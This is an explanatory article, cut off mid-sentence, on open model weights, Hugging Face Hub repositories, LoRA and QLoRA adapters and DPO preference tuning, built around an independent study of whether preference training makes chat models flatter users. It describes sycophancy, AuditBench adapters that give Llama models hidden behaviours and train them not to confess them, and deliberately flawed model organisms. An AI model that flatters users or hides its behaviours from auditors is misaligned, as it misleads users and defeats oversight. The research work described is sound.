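# Published model weights, adapters and hosted demos, and what they enable for independent alignment experiments

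## What is shared when a model, an adapter or a demo is published?

A language model is a program that continues a text. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights as files. The best-known website for sharing these files is the Hub, which the company Hugging Face runs. People also use it to share datasets, demos that run in a browser, and adapters, which are small files that change how a model behaves.

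Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend, use these files for experiments they could not otherwise afford. For example, if a laboratory reports that a certain kind of training causes models to flatter their users, an outsider can check the claim by applying that training to a published model. Training a capable model from scratch would cost far more than a lone researcher can pay.

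A researcher with one rented graphics processor and no ties to a laboratory might want to know whether training a chat model on people's preferences makes it more likely to agree with users who are wrong. She would download a model, train an adapter for it, upload the adapter with a description and open a demo.

### The download

She begins by choosing a base model, the model from which a fine-tune or an adapter starts. A chat model that a company has already trained to follow instructions can be the base model for her experiment, although many papers reserve the term for a model that has had only its first, general round of training.

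A published model usually consists of a few large files of weights, a short configuration file that describes the model's architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. A researcher who has downloaded the files can run the model offline, record the numbers that pass through its layers while it answers, and train it further, even if the developer later deletes the original.

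An open-weights model has trained parameters that anyone can download, with or without the training data and code. Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definitions of the term, also requires the code and detailed information about the data. Few well-known models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the required information about its data. The Open Source Initiative likewise writes of the many AI projects online, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, that public availability "does not necessarily imply meaningful openness".

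Suppose the base model agrees with mistaken users before she trains it. She can measure how often it does so, but without the training data she cannot look for the documents that taught it to, or rule out that her test questions were among them. A fully open model would let her do both. Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the Olmo models, publishes training data and data mixes as well as intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from earlier points in training. She could use the checkpoints to find out when the habit first appeared. Mozilla cites a second example, a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with weights, data and training code.

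Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tracked downloads on the Hugging Face Hub and found that the share going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, open-weight models without disclosed training data had more downloads than models that met the open-source definition.

Her other option would have been a paid interface, usually called an API. She would send text to a company's server and receive text back, and the weights would stay with the company. Some companies also let customers train a model through an API, but they generally keep the trained weights too. She could measure what the model writes but could not examine its internals, and she could repeat the experiment a year later only if the company still offered the same model.

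A provider may also be forced to withdraw a hosted model. *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, retells a case from the opening letter of Mozilla's report. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not determine users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Mozilla has an interest in open software and chose an example that supports it, but experiments on a model still can't be repeated once nobody has access to it.

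Open-weight models are less capable than the strongest models, by an amount that depends on the task. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), put leading open models two to five months behind the closed models with similar scores. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, two open models solved 69% of tasks and the best model solved 74%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap probably matters little for a study of flattery, but it could rule out using open models to study behaviour that only the most capable models show.

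Machine learning researchers seem to accept this trade-off. The same report found that three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones at the latest editions of three large conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML).

### The adapter

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It starts from the base model's weights and changes them slightly. The model keeps most of its abilities, but some of its behaviour changes.

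In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the finished answer paired with each prompt. A researcher who wants a model to correct its users politely could write a few thousand polite corrections and train on them. SFT can't mark one answer as better than another because it treats every answer in the set as right.

Preference tuning adds that comparison. Each prompt has at least two answers, and a person or another model has judged which is better. Training then makes the model favour the answer judged better. The researcher needs this method because her suspicion is about the judgements. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a model that learns from their choices may learn to agree with people as well as to help them. She uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that trains the model directly on the pairs of answers, without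 a separate model to score them.

She trains an adapter rather than saving a complete new set of weights, which would take another 16 gigabytes. An adapter is a small file of added parameters that changes the base model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to the weights in compressed form, so her file may be tens of megabytes.

Another person who downloads the adapter can switch it on and off, which is awkward to do with a complete fine-tuned model. The base model is unchanged, so they can ask it the same question with and without the adapter, and any systematic difference comes from her training. The adapter is useless without the base model it fits, and someone who loads it onto a different version may get an error or, worse, a model that runs but behaves oddly. Nobody can recover her preference pairs from the file either. A critic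 who thinks the pairs were badly chosen can test the resulting behaviour, but has to ask her for the data unless she publishes it too.

### The repository

She uploads the adapter to a repository, a folder on the Hub with a version history. Each change to the files creates a new version with its own identifier, and the older versions normally remain available. If she replaces the adapter in March because of a bug, someone repeating her January experiment can still download the January file, as long as she wrote down which version she used.

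The repository's front page is its model card, which describes the model's origin, training, licence and limits, mostly in free text. A good card for her adapter would name the exact version of the base model, link to the preference pairs, list the training settings and warn that the model may now agree with false statements. The adapter will load even if the card is nearly empty.

At the top of the card sit a few lines that software can read. One is the licence tag, which tells visitors under what terms they may use the files. The uploader fills it in herself, and it may not match the terms of the base model. Another line names the base model, and the Hub uses it to draw the model tree, a display that links each base model to what people have made from it. The tree has four kinds of branch:

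- fine-tunes, which are complete sets of retrained weights
- adapters
- merges, which combine the weights of two or more models into one
- quantised copies, which store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory

Researchers can use the tree as an index. To check whether preference tuning has the same effect when others do it, they can open the base model's page and look through the adapters other people have trained for it. The index is incomplete because it relies on what uploaders declare. In its spring report on the Hub, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

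She could also make her repository gated, so that people can download its files only after they accept terms or she approves their request. Meta has gated its Llama models this way. The downloaded files are ordinary files, so only the terms stop people from passing them on. If her base model is gated and her adapter is not, a stranger can download the adapter immediately but still needs the base model's owner to grant them access before they can run it.

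### The demo

Finally, she opens a Space, a browser application hosted by Hugging Face. Visitors can type a false claim and see whether the model goes along with it, without downloading anything or having their own graphics processor. They can try claims she never thought of, which a fixed table of results does not allow. But they see only the model's text output. To train the model or look inside it, they need the weights and the adapter, which can be private even when the Space is public.

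The number of Spaces grew from one million to 1.44 million between January and August 2026, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, and Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at 1.5 million.

### How much is on the Hub, and how much of it people use

By the time of the autumn report, the Hub held more than 3 million public models and a million datasets. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, according to 凤凰网.

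Most of the models get very few downloads. Hugging Face's summer report, *State of Open Models*, counted 2.96 million public models, up from 2.43 million in January. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), the report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

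In March, Hugging Face's spring report said that approximately half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads, compared with 85.6% in the summer report. The Hub's growth cannot explain the increase. A model's lifetime downloads only go up, so an old model cannot drop below 200. Even if all of the roughly 530,000 models that the Hub gained by August had stayed under 200, the share would have risen only to about 59%. Either the two reports counted different sets of models or the spring figure was imprecise. The summer figure is more recent and more exact, so it is probably the better guide. The reports are compatible on the most popular models, with the top 200 accounting for 49.6% of downloads in the spring count.

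Models published by independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to roughly 37%, according to Hugging Face's spring report, which draws on Longpre and colleagues for the trend. The report mostly describes repackaging, in which individuals and small groups quantise, adapt and redistribute models that companies trained. For example, the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the summer report, notes that Qwen itself had published 54 of the 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers.

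The file an experimenter downloads may not come from the developer named in its title. Someone else may have quantised it, and quantisation can slightly change how a model behaves. Her model card should therefore name the repository and version as well as the model.

Qwen's large share of these counts also affects which experiments people run. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with between 180 and 210 new ones each day, and 82,506 for Google's models. The autumn report puts Qwen above 170,000. The counts are reasonably consistent. If the spring figure of 113,000 is for the end of 2025, the summer total implies about 180 additions a day. A researcher who picks Qwen has the most adapters to compare with her own, but she is working on a family that others have already studied heavily, and a finding that recurs across a hundred Qwen adapters may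 not hold for other models.

Download counts are a poor measure of what researchers use. Models with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion make up 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report. Small models dominate partly because ordinary hardware can run them and partly, according to the spring report, because automated systems inflate the numbers by fetching the same small model each time they test a piece of software. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoids part of the problem by following only about 1,500 mainline language models and by comparing downloads with other signs of use, such as derivatives and shares of the market for running models. An adapter from a small alignment experiment would not appear in that set, and on the Hub it would most likely fall within the 85.6%, though a single download is enough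 for a replication.

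## How does an adapter change a model, and why is it small?

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. As the model processes text, each layer multiplies lists of several thousand numbers by these matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix, whereas an adapter leaves the matrices unchanged and adds a small correction to the result of each multiplication. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common way to build that correction.

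### Two thin matrices

Call one of the model's matrices W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W, so training never changes it, and adds two new matrices beside it. A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, which the experimenter chooses along with a scaling constant, α. The adapted model then uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For an input x, A reduces the k numbers in x to r numbers, and B expands them to d numbers. The model multiplies the result by α/r and adds it to Wx.

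If W is 4096 by 4096, it holds 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4096 = 65,536 values each, or 131,072 together, 0.78% as many as W. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can respond to only 16 independent directions in the input, compared with 4096 for W. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning needs only a few directions, because the model already has most of the abilities it will use.

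Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base. Only B changes in the first step, because the gradient for A (which determines how training changes it) is multiplied by B, which is still zero. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

Dividing by the rank, r, keeps early updates about the same size at any rank. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that this makes the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, nearly independent of rank. An experimenter can therefore raise the rank without searching for a new learning rate.

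The experimenter also decides which matrices get a correction. A typical recent model has seven matrices in each layer. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three belong to the feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines got better results by including the MLP, and the number of trained parameters did not explain the difference. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 0.24 billion.

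When training ends, the software saves every A and B in one file and writes a short configuration file with the rank, α, the list of adapted matrices and the name of the base model. Both files are needed because the size of the correction depends on α, which is not stored in A or B.

### From one matrix to a 70-billion-parameter model

For each matrix it modifies, a rank-r adapter adds r × (inputs + outputs) values. The count below assumes a rank-64 adapter on all seven matrices in each of Llama 70B's 80 layers, and on nothing else.

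| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Values in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| Attention: key | 8,192 | 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Attention: value | 8,192 | 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Attention: output | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| MLP: gate | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,359,296 |
| MLP: up | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,359,296 |
| MLP: down | 28,672 | 8,192 | 2,359,296 |
| One layer | | | 10,354,688 |
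| 80 layers | | | 828,375,040 |

At 16 bits (two bytes) per value, the adapter takes up 1.7 GB, while the full model, with about 70.6 billion parameters, takes up about 141 GB. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists the full model as thirty separate weight files.

People do train adapters on all seven matrices. The Hub user belztjti published a configuration file for Llama 3 70B, *raw64 / adapter_config.json*, that sets the rank to 64, lists exactly these seven matrices and doesn't restrict the layers.

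The total can be checked against a released adapter. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained rank-64 adapters on Llama 3.3 70B to make models with hidden behaviours. The weights file in one repository, *auditing-agents/llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, is 3.31 GB. That is twice the figure above and equals 828 million values at four bytes each, so the team evidently saved the adapter at 32 bits. An attention-only adapter of the same rank and precision would be about 1.05 GB.

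AuditBench has 56 variants of the Llama model. They would fill about 7.9 TB as complete models at 16 bits, but only 234 GB as one base model (141 GB) and 56 rank-64 adapters (93 GB). They actually need somewhat more than that, because each variant combines an adapter that instils a behaviour with another that trains the model not to confess it. If both have rank 64 and both are saved at 32 bits, the base and 56 pairs take about 512 GB, a fifteenth of the space the complete models would need. Someone who already has the base model can add a variant by downloading a few gigabytes. The team's Hub account, auditing-agents, lists 154 model repositories, some of them for Qwen models. Hu and colleagues made a similar calculation for GPT-3, where a hundred adapted models would take 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

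Some adapters are much larger than their rank implies. *hullm-llama-new / adapter_config.json*, from another Hub user, laspebro, specifies rank 16 on a 70B Llama model, which comes to about 0.4 GB at 16 bits. But it also includes a setting that saves full copies of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into tokens. These copies add about 4.2 GB.

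### Training on a quantised base

Training an adapter requires running the whole base model, even though the adapter file is small. Suppose the researcher from the previous section picks a model with 8 billion parameters. For full fine-tuning she would need 16 GB for the weights and another 16 GB for their gradients. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each trained value, which take 64 GB at 32 bits. The total is 96 GB, not counting the intermediate results for each batch of text. With a rank-16 adapter she trains about 42 million values, so the gradients and averages take roughly half a gigabyte, but the frozen weights still take 16 GB.

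QLoRA reduces the memory for those frozen weights by storing them at 4 bits each instead of 16. The software groups the weights into small blocks, saves a scale for each block and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. When a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits for the multiplication, then discards the copy. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to A and B, which stay at higher precision because training changes them by small amounts.

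Her base model now takes about 4 GB. A 70B model takes about 35 GB instead of 141 GB, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a single 48 GB graphics processor is enough to fine-tune one. The conversion takes some time, and the rounding slightly changes the model she is training on.

LoRA also saves computation. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning performs three multiplications that take similar amounts of computation: one to run the model forward, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and one to find the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller multiplications for A and B, so a training step takes slightly more than two-thirds as much computation. LoRA can need more steps, however, which offsets part of the saving. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), adapters of rank 8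 and 64 took 1.56 and 1.13 times as many steps as full fine-tuning to reach the same stage of a reasoning task, but used 0.95 and 0.85 times the computation. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Switching off, merging and scaling

The software can keep BA separate from W and add their outputs each time. Skipping the addition switches the adapter off and leaves exactly the base model. A server can also hold one base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each user's request. The extra multiplications make the model slightly slower.

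Merging the adapter into the base lets the model run at the base's speed. The software computes W + (α/r)BA once and saves the result in place of W. The merged model takes up as much space as a fully fine-tuned one. Anyone who has the adapter can in principle subtract it again, but at 16 bits the software rounds each sum, so subtraction may not restore the original numbers exactly. If the base is stored at 4 bits, the software has to round the merged weights much more coarsely, which can erase part of a small change.

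Adapters for the same base can also be added together:

W′ = W + (α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + (α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

Combining two adapters means adding their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the matrices first would give (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, terms that nobody trained. Even the correct sum doesn't guarantee that the behaviours combine, because each layer's changes alter the input to the next. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by training the adapter against confession while the behaviour adapter was loaded and frozen, so the combined model was the one they had trained. Two adapters trained separately may interfere with each other.

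The size of the correction can be changed as well. Suppose she wants a model that lies a fraction q of the way from the base to her fine-tune. The weighted average of the two is

(1 − q)W + q(W + (α/r)BA) = W + (qα/r)BA

so multiplying α by q has the same effect as averaging the two complete sets of weights. If α is 32, changing it to 16 in the configuration file puts the model halfway between them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, use this method to keep a trained-in behaviour while recovering some of the base model's ordinary abilities. The researcher could use it to measure how often her model agrees with false claims at q = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without any more training. The weights move in a straight line, but the behaviour may not. It might hardly change up to 0.5 and then rise quickly. The method also covers only the low-rank matrices, so it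 would leave complete layers such as laspebro's at full strength.

### Why an adapter needs its exact base model

Training fits the difference BA to one particular W, so an adapter may behave oddly on another version of its base model. The 70B versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 have matrices of the same shapes, so an adapter trained on one will load onto another without an error, but the trained behaviour may be weaker or missing.

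The configuration file is supposed to prevent this by identifying the base model, but it may not do so precisely. belztjti's file lists the base as a folder on the uploader's machine, "/notebooks/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct", and leaves the field for its exact version empty. Other users can guess the model from the folder's name but cannot confirm that its files were unmodified.

Sometimes an adapter's starting point is itself a fine-tuned model. alignment-handbook's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* is an adapter trained with DPO, and its model card lists the starting point as *zephyr-7b-sft-qlora*, which was also trained with an adapter. Anyone repeating the experiment has to reconstruct that earlier model first. The card lists the learning rate, batch size, random seed and software versions, but the sections on the model and its data contain only "More information needed".

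Precision matters for a similar reason. The base in laspebro's configuration is a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B, so training fitted the adapter to rounded weights, and the adapter may partly compensate for the rounding. The 16-bit original doesn't need that compensation. The difference is probably small for most uses, but someone measuring a small change in behaviour should test the adapter at the precision its trainer used.

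The input must also follow the format used in training. A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Training associates the new behaviour with text in that format, and a different template changes the input even when the user types the same words. The AuditBench repository therefore includes a tokenizer and a chat template with the adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their models a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which told each model that it was "PRISM-4", the fictitious assistant in its training data. A tester who omits this prompt may see less of the hidden behaviour and wrongly conclude that the adapter has failed.

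### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

If a laboratory changed all of a model's weights and an independent researcher trains only an adapter, a negative result could be due to her method. How likely that is depends mostly on how much the model has to learn and how carefully she chooses the training settings.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and many learning rates. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank adapters had nearly the same learning curves as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did.

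In reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and gets a reward for right answers, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines explains that the rewards carry little information compared with the adapter's size. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits if each attempt is marked only right or wrong, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8B model has about 3 million parameters. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, gives instructions for reproducing the experiments with its own training software.

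A later paper, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), largely supports these results for supervised fine-tuning, with a small but consistent advantage for full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge trained nine models on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss (the error in predicting the next token) in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap narrowed as models grew. In a separate test on two of the models, raising the rank above 64 brought almost no further gain. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times that for full fine-tuning, not ten times, so reusing a full fine-tuning rate puts LoRA at a serious disadvantage. Choosing a more elaborate version of LoRA may matter less, since several variants performed similarly in *Learning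 Rate Matters* (2026) once each had a suitable learning rate.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison on more than 100 tasks in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. It also cites a study that repeated training with 10 to 20 random seeds and found that LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

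In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent failure of adapters to match full fine-tuning. They trained a 3B model to book travel by following a 14-step flowchart, which it had to learn from example conversations. A judge model scored 200 simulated conversations from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for completing the procedure correctly, while adapters of rank 16 to 128 scored between 2.10 and 2.54. The adapted models nearly always reached an ending but often skipped steps. On a 55-step insurance procedure, an 8B model scored 4.47 with full fine-tuning and 2.10 with a rank-128 adapter.

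Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA. They also set α to twice the rank, so by Thinking Machines' analysis the early updates were about eight times as large at rank 128 as at rank 16. This could help explain why the highest rank did worst. It probably does not explain the whole gap, since every adapter did badly even though the product of α and the learning rate ranged from well below to somewhat above O'Neill and colleagues' best setting.

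Their explanation is that procedures need a high-rank change. They found that the best possible rank-128 approximation of the update from full fine-tuning would capture only 43% to 51% of it, measured by the squared size of the changes. But nothing in full fine-tuning favours a low-rank solution, so a high-rank update does not prove that a low-rank one would fail. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, which found that full fine-tuning's updates needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, yet a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on instruction tuning.

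More worrying for alignment experiments, the travel adapter behaved worse than the full fine-tune even though its loss on held-out conversations was lower, at 0.81 against 0.89. Thinking Machines relied mainly on loss in its supervised tests, and O'Neill and colleagues' 98% is also a measure of loss. They checked that judged performance improved as loss fell, but only among runs that used the same model, data and training method, so their check does not establish that an adapter and a full fine-tune with similar losses will behave alike.

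LoRA and full fine-tuning may also have different side effects. In a reinforcement-learning experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers identical to the base model's. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's word choices less during instruction tuning. These smaller changes are useful if she wants to isolate one behaviour, but an adapter could fail to reproduce a side effect that appears when a laboratory trains every weight.

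The comparisons by Thinking Machines, O'Neill and Dennis cover supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, not DPO. A preference label records only which of two answers is better, so by Thinking Machines' reasoning a few thousand labels should need little adapter capacity. But the answers contain much more information, and DPO could teach the model some of that too. If her adapter fails to reproduce a reported effect, she should try several learning rates and a higher rank on all seven matrices before doubting the original result.

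## What does it take to repeat a preference-tuning result?

The researcher who suspects that people's preferences teach models to flatter now has a base model and a way to train an adapter for it. She still needs pairs of answers to train on, training code, some hours on a GPU and a way to measure how the model has changed. Others have already published much of this.

### How DPO learns from a pair of answers

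A DPO training example consists of a prompt, x, a preferred answer, y⁺, and a rejected answer, y⁻. Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and one answer agrees while the other corrects the mistake. If the person judging them prefers the answer that agrees, it becomes y⁺ even though it is false.

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. DPO compares this probability under the model in training, π, with the probability under the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it was before DPO began:

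log-ratio of y = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The log-ratio is zero if training has left the answer's probability unchanged, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of y⁺ − log-ratio of y⁻])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the experimenter chooses. The number inside the brackets of σ is the margin.

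Suppose partway through training the better answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the worse one −3. The model is then about seven times as likely as the reference to write the better answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the worse one. If β is 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622, or 0.474. At the start of training both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.693.

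Pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence on the next update. This pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

They derived the loss from an older and more laborious method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes many answers and learns to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible model under this scheme satisfies

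r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where r is the reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so it is impractical to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair. If the chance that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is the assumption of the standard Bradley–Terry model, then Z(x) cancels out and the DPO loss remains. The first term, β times the log-ratio, is called the implicit reward. Anyone who wants to program it should copy the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, because the best-known recipe built on DPO, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *ZEPHYR*, prints it without the logarithm. Their training objective, a few lines further down, is correct.

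β determines how far the model has to move before a pair stops mattering. With the same log-ratios of +2 and −3, a β of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.079, so the pair has little left to teach. A β of 0.01 gives 0.669, as if training had hardly begun, and the model will keep moving away from the reference.

A low β can ruin a model. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with seven values of β and scored each result on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, and at 0.002 the model lost almost all of its ability. The right value also depends on the task. In *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026), a study of models that write dictionary definitions, values between 0.1 and 0.4 made the output more varied when the aim was to make it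 less varied, and the team settled on 0.5. A researcher who copies β from a paper on a different task may get a failure that is not evidence against her hypothesis.

### Why adapters suit DPO

DPO needs probabilities for every answer from two models, the one being trained and a frozen reference. In full fine-tuning, the reference for the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section would take up another 16 GB of memory, unless the software computes the reference probabilities beforehand and stores them.

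Training an adapter doesn't require a second copy of the model, because the base model with the adapter switched off can serve as the reference. The software runs each preference pair with the adapter on and with it off, and updates only the adapter.

This works only if the base model is the right reference. If the model first learned to chat through a supervised fine-tuning adapter, switching off every adapter also removes that training. The 2024 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for its DPO software, describes three solutions. The experimenter can load two full copies of the model, which wastes memory. She can merge the first adapter into the base and train a new one on top, although she then has to convert a 4-bit base to higher precision and possibly quantise it again. Or she can load the first adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other as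 the reference. The researcher studying flattery avoids the problem because her base is a finished chat model.

Preference tuning takes little code. The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* has an example of about ten lines that downloads a small Qwen model and a public preference dataset and trains an adapter. The software uses the model's starting state as the reference unless the user supplies another. Swapping the better and worse answers in the data would make the same program train the opposite behaviour. Some model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, are made with DPO.

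### Zephyr

In 2023, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face used DPO to turn Mistral 7B, an open-weights model, into a chat model called Zephyr. They collected no human judgments of their own. For supervised fine-tuning, they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated. Their first model made capitalisation mistakes and, when asked how to clean a car, said it had no personal experiences, so they filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations.

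For DPO, the team used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all scored by GPT-4. In each pair, they used the answer with the highest average score as the better one and picked the worse one at random from the other three. They trained all the weights for three passes over the pairs, with β set to 0.1. Their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers to two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model was slightly ahead, with a win rate of 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%.

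The team also left out parts of the recipe to see which ones mattered:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 |
| The same, then supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 |

Without supervised fine-tuning, the model did not learn the conversation format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Training the model to imitate the best answers did not help, so the gain seems to come from comparing better and worse answers. But one pass of DPO added only 0.36 points, and GPT-4 had supplied both the training scores and the test scores. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 gives higher scores to long answers and to models that learned from it. A model could therefore gain 0.36 points by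 learning what GPT-4 scores highly, without becoming more useful to people.

"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" states that the model was trained for helpfulness and that safety was not considered. When the researchers asked Zephyr to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer. Anyone who uses Zephyr to study refusals is therefore starting with a model that nobody trained to refuse.

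In studies of honesty, another problem is that the training data may contain the test questions. UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. *OLMo* (2024) removed those prompts before using the dataset. Tunstall and colleagues report a TruthfulQA score for Zephyr but do not mention removing them, so the score may partly reflect training on the test questions. A researcher measuring agreement with false claims should check whether her test questions appear in her training data.

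The team published its code, settings and processed data as the alignment handbook, which people still use. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a modified DPO designed to work with the handbook, tested on open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with UltraFeedback and other public datasets.

### What a published training log reveals

The handbook's account on the Hub also has an adapter version, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, which the previous section described as poorly documented. Its training log is more useful than the rest of its card. The run used eight GPUs, 64 pairs per step and one pass through the data. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the one in Tunstall and colleagues' full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found the same factor for LoRA.

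alignment-handbook does not list β, but the log contains enough to work it out. Between step 100 and the end of training, the average log-probability of the better answers fell by 90.6 and their implicit reward fell by 0.906. Since the reward is β times the log-ratio, β must have been 0.01. The figures for the worse answers give the same value. The adapter is therefore not simply the Zephyr recipe with LoRA substituted for full fine-tuning, because β is a tenth of the value in the original and the run made one pass instead of three.

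At the end of training, the better answer had the higher implicit reward in 74% of test pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure was already 70% after a tenth of the training. This accuracy measures how the model ranks two answers that someone else wrote, and a model can rank answers well without writing good ones.

The average rewards changed as follows:

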